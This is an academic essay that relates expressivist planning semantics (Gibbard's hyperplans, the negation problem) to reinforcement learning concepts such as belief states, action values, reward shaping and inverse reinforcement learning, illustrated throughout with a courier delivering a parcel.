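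b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′, a) Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability that the act led to *s′*, and the factor in front adjusts it for how well *s′* fits the observation. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. A belief-state policy assigns an act, or probabilities over acts, to every belief state.

The courier with the smudged label thinks each house is equally likely to be the right one. She earns 10 for delivering to the right house and nothing for delivering to the wrong one. At the fork she can now also Ask a passer-by, which takes one step. Each answer has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others.

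| Probability that house A is right | Value of going Left now | Value of asking first | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 6.48 | Ask |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.05 | Left |

When her probability for house A is 0.5, going Left is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. If she asks and hears "house A", her probability for A rises to 0.8, and going Left is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. Hearing "house B" would make her just as confident of the other house. Asking is therefore worth 7.2 one step later, or 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48 now. A second question would make her more confident on average, but not by enough to justify the delay. The best policy is to ask once and follow the answer.

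A courier who has heard "house A" once and "house B" once is back at 0.5, and the policy gives her the same act as a courier who has asked nobody. Ignoring the difference costs her nothing, because a belief state contains everything in the agent's history that bears on future states and rewards. (It is usually far harder to compute a best policy over belief states than over states the agent can see.)

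A belief-state policy therefore meets Gibbard's requirement without any extra rule. If everything the agent has to go on is the same on two occasions, her belief state will be the same, and so will her act. The policy is in one way stricter than Gibbard's requirement, which would allow different acts for the two couriers at 0.5 because one remembers conversations the other never had.

### Hyperplans that take information as input

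If a hyperplan has to permit the same acts on subjectively equivalent occasions, it responds only to the agent's subjective predicament. Yalcin suggests that we might as well define it on such predicaments directly. He represents a predicament by a body of information, which is a set of centred worlds, and he assumes that each body of information determines a set of options. A hyperplan then gives the permitted subset of those options. If Holmes's information is B, he thinks he ought to pack when this condition holds:

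For every hyperplan *h* that Holmes leaves open, every act in h(B) is one in which he packs.

Under Gibbard's definition, we take each world that Holmes leaves open and check it using its paired hyperplan, whereas under Yalcin's we apply each hyperplan once, to everything Holmes knows.

Yalcin's first argument for the change concerns Holmes, who thinks he ought to pack until he learns that he has missed the train. He seems only to have gained information, without changing his views about what to do in various predicaments. In the original model, the natural way to represent a gain in information is to remove the fact-plan pairs that conflict with it. But if every pair required packing before the news, every remaining pair still does, so removing pairs can't make Holmes stop thinking that he ought to pack.

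Information-based hyperplans avoid this problem. The same hyperplan can require packing given B and permit not packing given B plus the news, because these are different inputs. Belief-state policies work the same way. Under the same policy, the courier ought to ask when her probability is 0.5, and stop asking and go when it reaches 0.8.

However, the argument is a weaker objection to Gibbard than it looks. Each centred world has a time marked in it, so the model would have to replace all of Holmes's centred worlds as time passed, even if he learned nothing. This leaves Gibbard free to reply that the news can change Holmes's beliefs without changing his plans. Yalcin acknowledges in a note that the matter depends partly on how we should update beliefs about our own place in the world.

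His second argument concerns advice. John's puppy and Niko's kitten have both been poisoned. There is only enough antidote left for one of them, and it costs too much. Jay, who knows all this, thinks John ought to steal the antidote for his puppy and Niko ought to steal it for his kitten. John and Niko can't both succeed, but Jay's view seems coherent.

On a textbook approach to the logic of obligation, what ought to happen is whatever happens in all the ideal worlds. No world contains both thefts, so on this approach it can't be that both ought to happen. Yalcin's solution starts with Jay's information. He moves the marker in each centred world to Niko and asks what the hyperplans permit given the result. Then he does the same for John. The two resulting bodies of information differ, so a hyperplan can require a theft given each.

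Gibbard's original hyperplans can do this too. John's predicament and Niko's are separate occasions, and a hyperplan can require stealing on both. The two approaches differ only when Jay knows more than the pet owners. Suppose Jay has seen the chemist move the antidote from a red cabinet to a blue one, while Niko still believes it is in the red one. Jay may well think that Niko ought to break into the blue cabinet. Niko can't tell where the antidote is, so Gibbard's hyperplan must permit him the same acts wherever it is. It therefore can't require him to break into the blue cabinet only when the antidote is there. Yalcin's hyperplan can require this, because Jay's information includes where the antidote is. Yalcin distinguishes thinking about what to do in Niko's position, in the world as Jay takes it to be, from thinking about what to do in that position with Niko's beliefs as well.

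However, no one could have the resulting information as a belief state. According to it, the believer is Niko, the antidote is in the blue cabinet, and Niko believes that it is in the red one. To believe all this, Niko would have to believe both that the antidote is in the blue cabinet and that he doesn't believe it is. The same problem arose when Yalcin added the missed train to Holmes's information. Yalcin assumes that anyone who believes something must at least leave open that they believe it, and both bodies of information violate this.

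In the courier's problem, a better-informed adviser causes no such trouble. Someone who knows that house A is right can look up what the courier's policy gives for a probability of 1, which is Left. The courier can do the same to work out what she should do if house A is right. A probability of 1 is a possible belief state because the hidden state consists only of facts about the parcel and the road, not about the courier's mind. If it also included her beliefs, the difficulty would return, because she could not coherently be certain both that house A is right and that she is unsure which house is right.

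A belief-state policy does cover some belief states that the courier will never be in. She can't get from 0.5 to exactly 0.6 through any series of answers. But another courier could start at 0.6 and follow the policy, whereas nobody could follow a hyperplan's instructions for Yalcin's impossible inputs. This is a problem for his account of what makes a hyperplan the right model of someone's mind, because that account relies on how people tend to act on their plans. No one's actions could show what they permit given information that no one could believe. Yalcin would have to look for evidence elsewhere, perhaps in the advice people give or in what they conclude when they suppose that the train has gone.

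## Permitted, required and undecided

Suppose the courier's policy gives Left at the fork. We can't tell from the policy whether she forbids Right or thinks it just as good. Four of the seven possible sets of permitted acts contain Left, either alone, with Right, with Wait, or with both. At each house, a policy that gives Deliver fits a hyperplan that requires delivering and also one that permits either act. So 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 of the 63 hyperplans permit everything in the policy "Left at the fork, Deliver at both houses". (An engineer who also has the value function can work out which acts tie for best, but that is further information.)

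Listing several policies doesn't distinguish permission from indecision. If one policy on the list goes Left and another goes Right, she may think both roads are okay, or she may think only one is and not have worked out which. We can't tell from the list unless we already know whether she has finished deciding.

### Defining "required" from the permitted acts

A hyperplan *p* gives a non-empty set p(s) of permitted acts on each occasion *s*. Let X be any set of the available acts, such as all the acts in which the courier leaves the fork. Then:

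- X is required if every act in p(s) is in X.
- X is permitted if at least one act in p(s) is in X.
- X is forbidden if no act in p(s) is in X.

For example, if a hyperplan permits Left and Right at the fork, it has these consequences:

| Way of acting | Acts included | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the fork | Left, Right | Required |
| Going Left | Left | Permitted but not required |
| Not going Left | Right, Wait | Permitted but not required |
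| Waiting | Wait | Forbidden |

Every permitted act is in X exactly when no permitted act is outside X. So X is required exactly when its omission is not permitted, and X is permitted exactly when its omission is not required. We can therefore define either notion from the other. Logicians call such a pair of notions duals. "All" and "some" are a familiar example, since all swans are white exactly when it is false that some swan is not white.

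Because p(s) is never empty, whatever is required is also permitted. If p(s) were empty, it would be trivially true of any way of acting X both that every permitted act is in X and that no permitted act is in X, so every way of acting would be both required and forbidden.

If X and Y are both required, every permitted act falls under both, so doing X and Y together is also required. Permissions don't combine this way. Left and Right can both be permitted even though nobody can take both roads at once. This difference causes much of the trouble with negation discussed below.

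Some accounts start with three categories instead of two. In *Negation, expressivism, and intentionality*, Pérez Carballo (2019) uses a version of Gibbard's earlier systems of norms. In this version, a complete norm sorts courses of action into required, forbidden and merely permitted (permitted but not required). That definition allows a norm to require Left and also require Right. A hyperplan can't do this, because its permitted set would have to contain only Left and also contain only Right.

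### Permitting both roads and not having decided

The duality holds within each hyperplan, but it can fail for a person's opinions. A courier who hasn't thought about the choice might believe neither that Left is required nor that anything else is permitted.

If she has forbidden waiting, and we leave the houses aside for now, three hyperplans remain for the fork. L permits only Left, R permits only Right, and B permits both. Any non-empty set of these can represent her state of mind, which gives seven possibilities.

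| Hyperplans she leaves open | What she has settled about the roads |
|---|---|
| L | Left is required |
| R | Right is required |
| B | Both are permitted |
| L, R, B | Neither road's status |
| L, B | Left is permitted, but Right is undecided |
| R, B | Right is permitted, but Left is undecided |
| L, R | Only one is permitted, but not which |

A courier who permits both roads at a fork is indifferent in the relevant sense. She has decided that either road will do, whereas an undecided courier hasn't answered the question of what to do there.

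The two couriers differ in what they must do to forbid Right. The undecided courier can rule out R and B, which leaves L, and so make up her mind without giving up any earlier opinion. The indifferent courier has only B open, and ruling it out would leave nothing open, so she has to change her mind to forbid Right.

The two couriers also differ in whom they disagree with. Two people disagree about the roads if no hyperplan fits both their states of mind. The indifferent courier therefore disagrees with someone who requires Left, while the undecided courier disagrees with nobody.

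We might not see these differences in how a courier drives. She could go Left because she requires it of herself, or because she permits both roads and happened to pick that one. She could also have decided that Left is permissible without considering Right. Gibbard notes in his 2022 replies that people can act in a way they permit themselves before they have settled what else to permit.

If each hyperplan could permit only one act, B would not exist. The possible states would be L alone, R alone, and L with R, and none of these represents a courier who thinks both roads are okay.

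### Three places for "not"

Nicholas Unwin argued in papers from 1999 and 2001 that expressivists have trouble explaining the word "not". Schroeder illustrates the problem with a sentence about what somebody thinks is wrong. Adding "not" to "The courier thinks that dumping the parcel is wrong" can produce three different meanings, depending on where it goes. The new sentence could mean that she doesn't think dumping is wrong, that she thinks dumping is not wrong, or that she thinks *not* dumping is wrong, perhaps because the parcel contains a bomb.

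Now suppose that thinking an act wrong is simply disapproving of it. "The courier disapproves of dumping" has only two places for a "not".

| Opinion | In terms of disapproval | Hyperplans she leaves open at house A |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks dumping is wrong | Disapproves of dumping | Only the one that forbids Dump |
| Does not think dumping is wrong | Does not disapprove of dumping | At least one that permits Dump |
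| Thinks dumping is not wrong | ? | Only ones that permit Dump |
| Thinks not dumping is wrong | Disapproves of not dumping | Only the one that requires Dump |

The third column has no gap. Three hyperplans are possible at house A, which again gives seven states of mind. In six of them the courier does not think dumping is wrong. In three of those six she thinks dumping is not wrong, and in one of those three she thinks that not dumping is wrong. Schwartz and Hom (2014), in *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism*, call this nested pattern concentric.

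They point out that the pattern depends on some acts being merely permitted. They imagine a strict utilitarian who thinks an act is required if it maximises welfare and forbidden if it doesn't. For this utilitarian, thinking an act is not required is the same as thinking it forbidden, so two of the three negations collapse into one. (Even a strict utilitarian should probably permit some acts without requiring them. Left and Right tie for best at the fork, and the courier can't be required to take both.)

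Schroeder proves that we can't fill the gap in the table with disapproval of something else, and his proof applies equally to planning. Suppose that to think an act wrong is to plan not to do it. Then to think that dumping a parcel is *not* wrong must be to plan something that conflicts with not dumping it, and any such plan involves dumping it. By the same reasoning, to think that *not* dumping it is not wrong is to plan something that involves not dumping it. Somebody who thought both options okay would therefore have inconsistent plans. But a courier with a worthless parcel can coherently think it okay to dump it and okay not to.

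The proof assumes that two opinions can conflict only if they are the same attitude towards incompatible things. Schroeder calls this kind of conflict A-type inconsistency, and his models for it are belief and intention. It is inconsistent to believe that it is raining and also believe that it isn't, or to intend to pack and also intend not to. Not every attitude works this way, since it is consistent to wonder whether it is raining and also wonder whether it isn't. He thinks expressivists may rely on A-type inconsistency because intention shows that a practical attitude can give rise to it.

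The obvious alternative is to add a second attitude, which Schroeder calls tolerance, and say that to think dumping is not wrong is to tolerate it. Disapproval and tolerance would then be different attitudes towards the same act. Schroeder calls a conflict of that kind B-type inconsistency and thinks there are few good examples of it. If the two attitudes are distinct and we can't analyse either one, it is unclear why somebody couldn't have both.

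### Permission as disagreement

Gibbard explains permission without looking for a further thing to plan. Because he takes disagreement as basic, he can use it to explain negation. To accept the negation of a claim is to disagree with the claim, so to permit an act is to disagree with rejecting it.

The negation of an opinion leaves open exactly the hyperplans that the opinion excludes. "Dumping is wrong" leaves open only the hyperplan that forbids Dump at house A. "Dumping is not wrong" leaves open the other two, one of which requires dumping while the other permits either act. "Not dumping is wrong" leaves open only the one that requires dumping, so each of Unwin's negations has its own meaning.

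Schroeder denied this because of the misreading that Yalcin corrected in 2016. If no hyperplan could permit both an act and its omission, the last two negations would be the same. Yalcin adds in his 2022 chapter that the model can distinguish someone who thinks several acts are permitted from someone who has no view about which of them are.

Dreier (2006), in *Negation for expressivists*, had offered the same distinction as a repair to Gibbard's theory. As Schroeder describes the proposal, hyperplanners can never be undecided, but they can be indifferent, ranking two or more options equally at the top. This gives the right results, and Gibbard's formal definition already allowed for it. Dreier cautioned, however, that expressivists might not be entitled to assume the distinction between indifference and indecision, because it might be one of the things they need to explain.

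A realist can say that the indifferent courier believes that Right has the property of being permissible, and that the undecided courier lacks that belief. Expressivists can't appeal to such a property.

Gibbard answered in 2003 that planning itself includes the distinction. People can reject an alternative because they prefer another, or they can be indifferent and simply choose something else. Yalcin is surprised to find preference here, because Gibbard had presented planning as a state of mind separate from preference. Gibbard's answer also seems to imply that people who permit several acts don't prefer any of them to the others. That can't be true in general, because the courier may prefer the left road for its view and still think the right one is okay.

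Gibbard's later account avoids this problem because it identifies permitting and forbidding by their role in coming to act, not by what the agent would enjoy. The courier forbids Right by removing it from the acts she might pick, and permits it by settling that it stays among them. If she is undecided, she has done neither and may still need to think.

Schroeder says in a note that Gibbard can't accept Dreier's repair, because he needs hyperplanners who are never indifferent for a separate argument in his 2003 book. That argument is meant to show that normative terms pick out natural properties. It is hard to see why it would need such planners, even if it was written with them in mind. A hyperplan that permits several acts still determines exactly which acts are okay on every occasion, so Gibbard could presumably look for the property those acts share.

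### Schroeder's objection

Schroeder doesn't rest his case on the misreading. His main objection is that Gibbard's method assumes the inconsistency it was supposed to explain.

For the state of mind of a courier who thinks dumping is wrong to exclude the right hyperplans, she must disagree with a planner who permits both acts at house A. That planner doesn't require dumping, so the only conflict is that the courier forbids dumping and the planner permits it, which is a B-type conflict. According to Schroeder, Gibbard's method describes the state of mind we need as one that conflicts with thinking dumping wrong, but doesn't explain what the state is or why it conflicts.

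He compares this with the case of a woman who believes that permissibility and impermissibility are two separate properties, neither definable in terms of the other. She adds that nothing could have both, and that by "not permissible" she means "impermissible". Her view gives the right answers, but if the properties are unrelated, we have no explanation of why nothing could have both.

The problem gets worse with longer sentences. The courier may think that dumping is wrong and lying is wrong. The negation is that they are not both wrong, and somebody can accept that without tolerating either one in particular, so it seems to express yet another attitude. We can combine that sentence with others and negate the result, and so on without end. Expressivists would need infinitely many attitudes and would have to assume that each conflicts with the right others, whereas ordinary descriptive sentences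 need only belief, however complicated they are.

Schroeder's own solution is to give disapproval an internal structure. He suggests a general positive attitude called being for. Thinking that dumping is wrong is then being *for* blaming people for dumping, and thinking that it is not wrong is being for *not* blaming them. The conflict is now A-type, since these are the same attitude towards incompatible things. The extra structure also supplies the missing place for "not":

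- She is *not* for blaming for dumping.
- She is for *not* blaming for dumping.
- She is for blaming for *not* dumping.

This solution is elegant, but the choice of blaming matters more than Schroeder suggests. He remarks that we could equally analyse disapproval as being for avoiding an act. If avoiding an act just means not doing it, then being for not avoiding it is being for doing it. A courier who thought it okay to dump the parcel and okay not to would then be for dumping it and for not dumping it, which is the original problem again. Blaming works because we can blame people neither for dumping the parcel nor for delivering it.

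The solution also has a serious drawback. "Dumping is wrong and grass is green" is inconsistent with "dumping is not wrong" and also with "grass is not green". To cover both conflicts, Schroeder's explanation requires all of these sentences to express the same general attitude, so believing that grass is green must be a way of being for something. Schroeder accepts that expressivists are committed to this, but he isn't an expressivist and doesn't think the resulting theory is true.

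### Does anyone explain inconsistency?

Gibbard defends taking disagreement as basic by arguing that this is no worse than orthodox theories taking truth as basic.

Pérez Carballo gives a more detailed version of this reply. Descriptivists, who hold that moral sentences describe how things are, explain the conflict between "cannibalism is wrong" and "cannibalism is not wrong" in three steps. Accepting either sentence means believing what it represents, the two sentences represent incompatible things, and believing incompatible things is inconsistent. The last step is an assumption about belief that doesn't follow from the incompatibility of the contents alone. For example, someone can consistently think that rain is somewhat likely and that no rain is somewhat likely.

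Expressivists can give an explanation of the same form. To accept a moral sentence is to accept the set of norms that fit it. The sets for a sentence and its negation have no norm in common, and it is inconsistent to accept two such sets. Hyperplans work in the same way. There is one attitude of acceptance, and the conflict comes from the sets. Expressivists also don't need infinitely many attitudes, because a more complicated sentence has a different set, not a different attitude.

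Pérez Carballo quotes Dreier's 2009 worry that we may understand disagreement so easily only because we already think that sentences express real propositions. If so, expressivists can't borrow the notion. Pérez Carballo replies that on most plausible theories of how beliefs come to represent anything, what they represent doesn't explain why some of them conflict either. If he is right, everyone has the problem. This is a good defence of expressivism against descriptivism, but it doesn't explain why permitting conflicts with forbidding.

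Baker and Woods, in *Handling Rejection*, separate two tasks that Schroeder conflates. A theory of meaning can take it as basic that accepting a claim disagrees with rejecting it, just as more orthodox theories take it as basic that words refer to things. A further theory, about how words get their meanings, has to explain why the two attitudes disagree. On this approach, "the sun is a star" expresses acceptance of a content and "the sun is not a star" expresses rejection of the same content, so the disagreement is not between two incompatible contents.

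They use work by the logician Greg Restall to extend this to longer arguments. Logicians write

p, q ⊢ r, s

to mean that if *p* and *q* are both true, at least one of *r* and *s* is true. Restall reads it instead as the claim that it is incoherent to accept *p* and *q* while rejecting both *r* and *s*. The simplest case is A ⊢ A, which means that accepting a claim is incoherent with rejecting it. Baker and Woods start from this single kind of conflict and use rules to derive others, instead of assuming a new conflict for every sentence.

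One might object that rejection has to be defined using "not", since rejecting a claim means being committed to not accepting it. Baker and Woods agree, but reply that nobody can define such a basic word without circularity. The usual definition, on which "not P" is true exactly when P is not true, also uses "not".

Baker and Woods give a more unusual account of permission. They hold that saying "Bob may stand up" commits the speaker to objecting to any command that Bob stay seated. A courier who thinks both roads are okay is committed to objecting to "Don't go Left" and to "Don't go Right". These commitments are compatible, and an undecided courier has neither. So the account distinguishes indifference from indecision without mentioning preference. It is less clear how it applies to a courier alone at the fork, because Baker and Woods think these commitments make us answerable to other people.

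In *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, Incurvati and Schlöder also treat the conflict between assent and dissent as basic. They argue that this explains no less than a theory with only one attitude, because such a theory has to stipulate an inconsistency somewhere else. Schroeder's theory seems to do this, since it assumes that being for incompatible things is inconsistent, and belief and intention are only precedents for that assumption. In *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem*, Bex-Priestley and Gamester (2023) propose that expressivists explain what it is to *think* that two moral sentences are inconsistent, instead of what it is for them to be inconsistent.

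Schwartz and Hom think the trouble comes from words like "required", not from expressivism. They find the same nested pattern in sentences that nobody would analyse as expressing attitudes. If Sally is not a misanthrope, she may hate some people but not all, or she may hate nobody. The pattern arises because the meaning of "misanthrope" includes "everyone". The meaning of "senator" includes no such word, so the negation of "Sally is a senator" doesn't divide in this way. They also analyse loving tennis as liking everything about it, which is less convincing, since many people love tennis but dislike the scoring.

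In their view "required", "permitted" and "forbidden" contain hidden words of quantity too. The definitions given earlier fit this diagnosis well, since they use "every", "at least one" and "no". The condition for Holmes to think he ought to pack was that for every pair ⟨c, h⟩ he leaves open, every act in h(c) is one in which he packs. That condition has three places for "not":

- *Not* for every pair is every act in h(c) one in which he packs. He doesn't think he ought to pack.
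- For every pair, *not* every act in h(c) is one in which he packs. He thinks he needn't pack.
- For every pair, every act in h(c) is one in which he does *not* pack. He thinks he ought not to pack.

Schwartz and Hom agree with Schroeder that expressivists need more structure, but they would add a quantifier where he adds an activity such as blaming. They argue that this better preserves the link between thinking an act required and being moved to do it. That seems an advantage, because someone can favour blaming people who dump parcels without being much inclined to deliver one.

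However, given a hyperplan's set of permitted acts, the words of quantity explain why "packing is required" and "packing is not required" conflict, but not why it is inconsistent to put a single, fully specific act in the set and also leave it out. This is trivial for the function, since an act is either in p(s) or not, but we still need to know why a person's permitting an act conflicts with forbidding it.

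Gibbard's account of how these states lead to action suggests an answer. A courier who both permitted and forbade going Left would have settled that Left stays among the acts she might pick, and also that it doesn't. Whatever she then did, one of these states would have failed to perform its function. Baker and Woods similarly suggest that incoherent combinations of attitudes are those that malfunction. Schroeder might reply that a malfunction isn't by itself a logical inconsistency, but neither is the conflict between intending to pack and intending not to pack, which is his own example of a practical inconsistency that expressivists may rely on.

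## What a value function says that a hyperplan does not

A hyperplan that forbids both waiting at the fork and dumping the parcel at house A does not show which act is worse. A courier who waits once loses only a little time, while one who dumps the parcel loses everything she could have earned. Reinforcement learning can express this difference because it starts from numbers and uses them to determine which acts are best.

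Alongside the state value v_π(s), each act has an action value. The action value q_π(s, a) is the expected return for an agent who takes act *a* in state *s*, even if the policy π would never choose it, and follows π afterwards:

q_π(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v_π(s′) ]

The optimal action-value function q∗ assumes instead that the agent makes the best choices after the first act:

q∗(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ maxₐ′ q∗(s′, a′) ]

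The highest optimal action value in a state is the state's optimal value, v∗(s).

For the courier, either road is worth 9, the best return from the fork. Waiting brings her back to the fork a step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. At the houses, each act is worth only its reward, because it ends the process.

| State | Act | Optimal action value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | Left | 9 | 0 |
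| Fork | Right | 9 | 0 |
| Fork | Wait | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Either house | Deliver | 10 | 0 |
| Either house | Dump | 0 | 10 |

The shortfall, v∗(s) − q∗(s, a), is what an agent loses by taking act a once in state s and choosing the best acts from then on.

### From values to permissions to a strategy

To turn the values into a hyperplan, we can permit exactly the acts that have no shortfall:

p(s) = { a : q∗(s, a) = v∗(s) }

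This gives {Left, Right} at the fork and {Deliver} at each house, which is one of the courier's 63 hyperplans. If we then choose one permitted act in each state, we get a strategy. There are two such strategies, one for each road.

A finite set of acts always includes at least one with the highest value, but an infinite set may not. De Bock (2020), in *Choice functions based on sets of strict partial orders*, gives the example of choosing the highest natural number. Every number has a higher one, so we have to reject them all. For this reason, De Bock allows the set of chosen options to be empty, but Gibbard doesn't. If somebody can name any sum of money and receive it, a hyperplan must permit naming some sum, even though there is always a better one.

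Turning values into permissions discards the size of each shortfall. That size matters when the courier doesn't know what situation she is in, as in a version of the smudged label example where the passer-by always knows which house is right.

| Act | Value if A is right | Value if B is right | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Right | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Ask | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

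If she knew the right house, asking would only waste a step, so the permitted set would be {Left} or {Right}. If she thinks the houses equally likely, asking is her best option. We can work this out by averaging each act's value across the two cases, but not from the two permitted sets, since neither contains Ask. A hyperplan can still require her to ask when she is unsure, but only as a separate entry.

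Reducing permissions to a strategy discards the ties, so a courier who sees a queue on the left road can't tell from her strategy that going Right would be just as good.

### Different rewards, same permissions

We can work backwards from action values to rewards. The expected reward for an act is its action value minus the discounted value of the state that follows, so for Left it is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that action values always determine the expected reward for each act. They leave open only how the reward varies with the state the act happens to lead to, which makes no difference as long as the average is the same.

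We can't recover the action values from the permitted acts. If the courier earned 20 for each parcel instead of 10, all her values would double, but the same acts would be best. Multiplying every reward by any other positive number also leaves the permitted acts unchanged.

A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. We choose any number Φ(s) as the "potential" of each state, with 0 for the end state, and change the rewards like this:

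r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The additions cancel over time. An agent who enters a state gains its discounted potential, and one step later she loses its potential, which discounting makes equal to the gain. Only the loss of the starting state's potential remains, and that is the same whatever she does. So every action value in state *s* falls by Φ(s), and the shortfalls don't change.

Suppose house A has a potential of 10 and every other state has 0. The courier now earns 9 for going Left. At house A she earns nothing for delivering and loses 10 for dumping. Left and Right are still tied, and she should still deliver at both houses, but an observer who saw these rewards might think that her employer wanted her to visit house A and didn't much care about parcels.

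Ng and colleagues also show that, apart from rescaling, these are the only safe changes if we know nothing more about the decision process. Any other change may produce a policy that is not optimal for the original rewards, and they trace some well-known bugs in reward design to such changes. For example, suppose the courier's employer adds a reward of 1 for each wait. Waiting forever is then worth 10, more than going to either house, so she never leaves the fork. A potential of −10 at the fork would also add 1 for each wait, but it would add 10 for taking either road, so she would still leave.

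When we do know the decision process, even more changes are safe. Skalse and colleagues characterise all the reward functions that make the same acts optimal. In effect, we can choose any value for each state and any positive shortfall for each forbidden act, then work out the rewards that produce them. The courier's problem has seven rewards, one for each act in each state. We can choose six numbers without changing her hyperplan: three state values and three shortfalls. The rewards have to satisfy only one equation, which makes Left and Right tie.

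We can even find rewards for any of the 63 hyperplans by giving 0 for each permitted act and −1 for each forbidden one. All the permitted acts then tie for best, including Dump if the hyperplan permits it. The resulting value function is trivial, because the rewards only restate the hyperplan in numbers.

The choice between reward functions that yield the same permissions matters once the roads change. Suppose roadworks turn the left road back towards the fork. With the original rewards, going Left now has the same effect as waiting, so only Right is best. With the shaped rewards, she still earns 9 each time she goes Left and can do so forever, for a total of 90, so only Left is best. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards can depend on the next state, many kinds of evidence from one environment reveal almost nothing about the rewards for acts whose effects are different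 in another.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's rewards from what the agent does. Somewhat surprisingly, we can learn more from an agent who makes mistakes. Suppose the courier chooses acts at random, with the probability of each act proportional to *e* raised to the power of its action value. She goes Left about 2.5 times as often as she waits, and delivers about 22,000 parcels for each one she dumps. From these ratios we can calculate the shortfalls of 0.9 and 10, which we could never learn from a courier who always took a best act. (This assumes we know how error-prone she is. Otherwise, large shortfalls look the same as a steady hand.)

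But the ratios depend only on differences between the action values in each state, so raising the value of every act in a state by the same amount doesn't change the agent's choices there. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) identifies this as the reason that behaviour doesn't determine rewards. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, explains that econometricians and machine learning researchers reached this result with the same model. Econometricians attribute the apparent randomness to influences that an observer can't see, while machine learning researchers assume that the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. In both versions, behaviour determines the rewards only up to a choice of potentials.

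Many reward functions can fit the same policy. According to a formula in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), we can take any policy that gives every act some chance, choose any values for the states, and find exactly one reward function that fits both. Behaviour also can't reveal the rewards for things that never happen, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this exception in its version of the result. If we don't already know where the agent's acts lead, we can't infer it from behaviour either. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) proves that the same optimal scores for acts can arise from different rewards together with different transition probabilities.

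One remedy is to assume that we know the reward for one act in each state. Kang credits the proof that this works to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. For the error-prone courier, we can assume that waiting and dumping earn nothing. Delivering is worth 10 more than dumping, so it must earn 10. Waiting is worth 0.9 times the value of the fork and also 0.9 less than the fork, so the fork must be worth 9. Left is therefore worth 9 too, all of which comes from the delivery that follows, so going Left earns nothing in itself. We can't test the assumption by watching her in this problem, because a different one would fit her behaviour equally well.

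*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has the weaker goal of finding rewards that approximately preserve the players' strategic behaviour, rather than the exact rewards. This is often enough in practice, and it is closer to recovering permissions than values.

We could also recover the sizes of shortfalls from the permissions in many different problems. Suppose we knew which acts are best for the courier under every possible reward function. If we gradually raised the reward for waiting, waiting would become one of the best acts when the reward reached 0.9, so its shortfall must have been 0.9. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) proves more generally that the optimal acts for every reward function determine how much better one act is than another when the same policy follows both. Batra's purpose is to recover the transition probabilities, but the point also applies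 to hyperplans.

The courier's three permitted sets don't show how much better or worse one act is than another. But a full hyperplan covers every possible occasion, including those on which somebody offers her different amounts of money to wait. If her permissions come from values, we can measure how bad waiting is by finding the smallest offer that makes it permitted. A full hyperplan may therefore contain this information, spread across occasions, though the definition of a hyperplan doesn't require permissions to come from values.

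### Permissions that do not come from values

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an act that is good enough without looking for the best. A courier who counts a value of 8 as good enough permits all three acts at the fork. She may know that waiting is worse than leaving and still permit waiting. Whether she can sensibly permit it on every visit is a separate question. If she raised her standard to 9.5, none of the acts would meet it. A hyperplan can't forbid every act, so she would need a fallback, such as permitting the best one.

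A hyperplan can also forbid the act with the highest value. Suppose a neighbour at house A offers the courier 20 for the parcel. Selling is worth twice as much as delivering, but she can still forbid it because the parcel isn't hers. An engineer could get the same result by subtracting a penalty of 11 from the reward for selling. But if the neighbour offered 25, selling would be worth 14 after the penalty, and the courier would sell. If there is no limit to the offers, no finite penalty will always stop her from selling. A hyperplan can leave selling out of the permitted set on every occasion, whatever the offer.

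A value function can't represent incomparable acts, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Suppose the parcel contains medicine. A sick child at house A needs it, and so does a sick doctor at house B, who could go on to treat other people. After long thought, the courier concludes that neither delivery is better. The small-improvement test checks whether they are equally good by adding a small bonus to one of them, such as a tip at house A. If they were equally good, the bonus would make that delivery better. In the original problem, for example, raising the reward at house A from 10 to 10.1 makes Left worth 9.09, and Right is no longer permitted. But the courier with the medicine may well think the tip is irrelevant and still permit both roads. In that case the deliveries are incomparable rather than equally good.

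On the original occasion, the hyperplan gives {Left, Right} whether the deliveries are equal or incomparable. We can see the difference only by also looking at the occasion with the tip. Even then, permitting both roads does not prove that the deliveries are incomparable. A satisficer who ignores any difference smaller than 1 would also permit both after the tip, although a larger tip might change her mind. Or the courier may be undecided, believing that one delivery is better but not knowing which.

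De Bock works with relations that allow incomparability. In a strict partial order, no option is better than itself, and "better than" is transitive: if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Two options are incomparable if neither is better, and we choose every option for which no available option is better. Such an order amounts to a ranking with ties only if incomparability is also transitive. Here it isn't, because Right is incomparable with Left both with and without the tip, but Left with the tip is better than Left without it.

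### When permissions come from a ranking

We can't tell from a single occasion whether the permitted acts come from a ranking, because we can always put the permitted acts at the top and the rest below. We need to see the same acts on different menus. Suppose that either road may be closed and that waiting is sometimes impossible, so the courier may face any selection of one or more acts from Left, Right and Wait. The economist Amartya Sen studied how choices from different menus should fit together, and his best-known conditions are these:

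- **Alpha.** An act that is permitted from a menu is still permitted if we remove some of the other acts.
- **Beta.** If two acts are both permitted from a menu and we add further acts, then both are still permitted or neither is.
- **Gamma.** An act that is permitted from each of two menus is permitted from the two menus combined.

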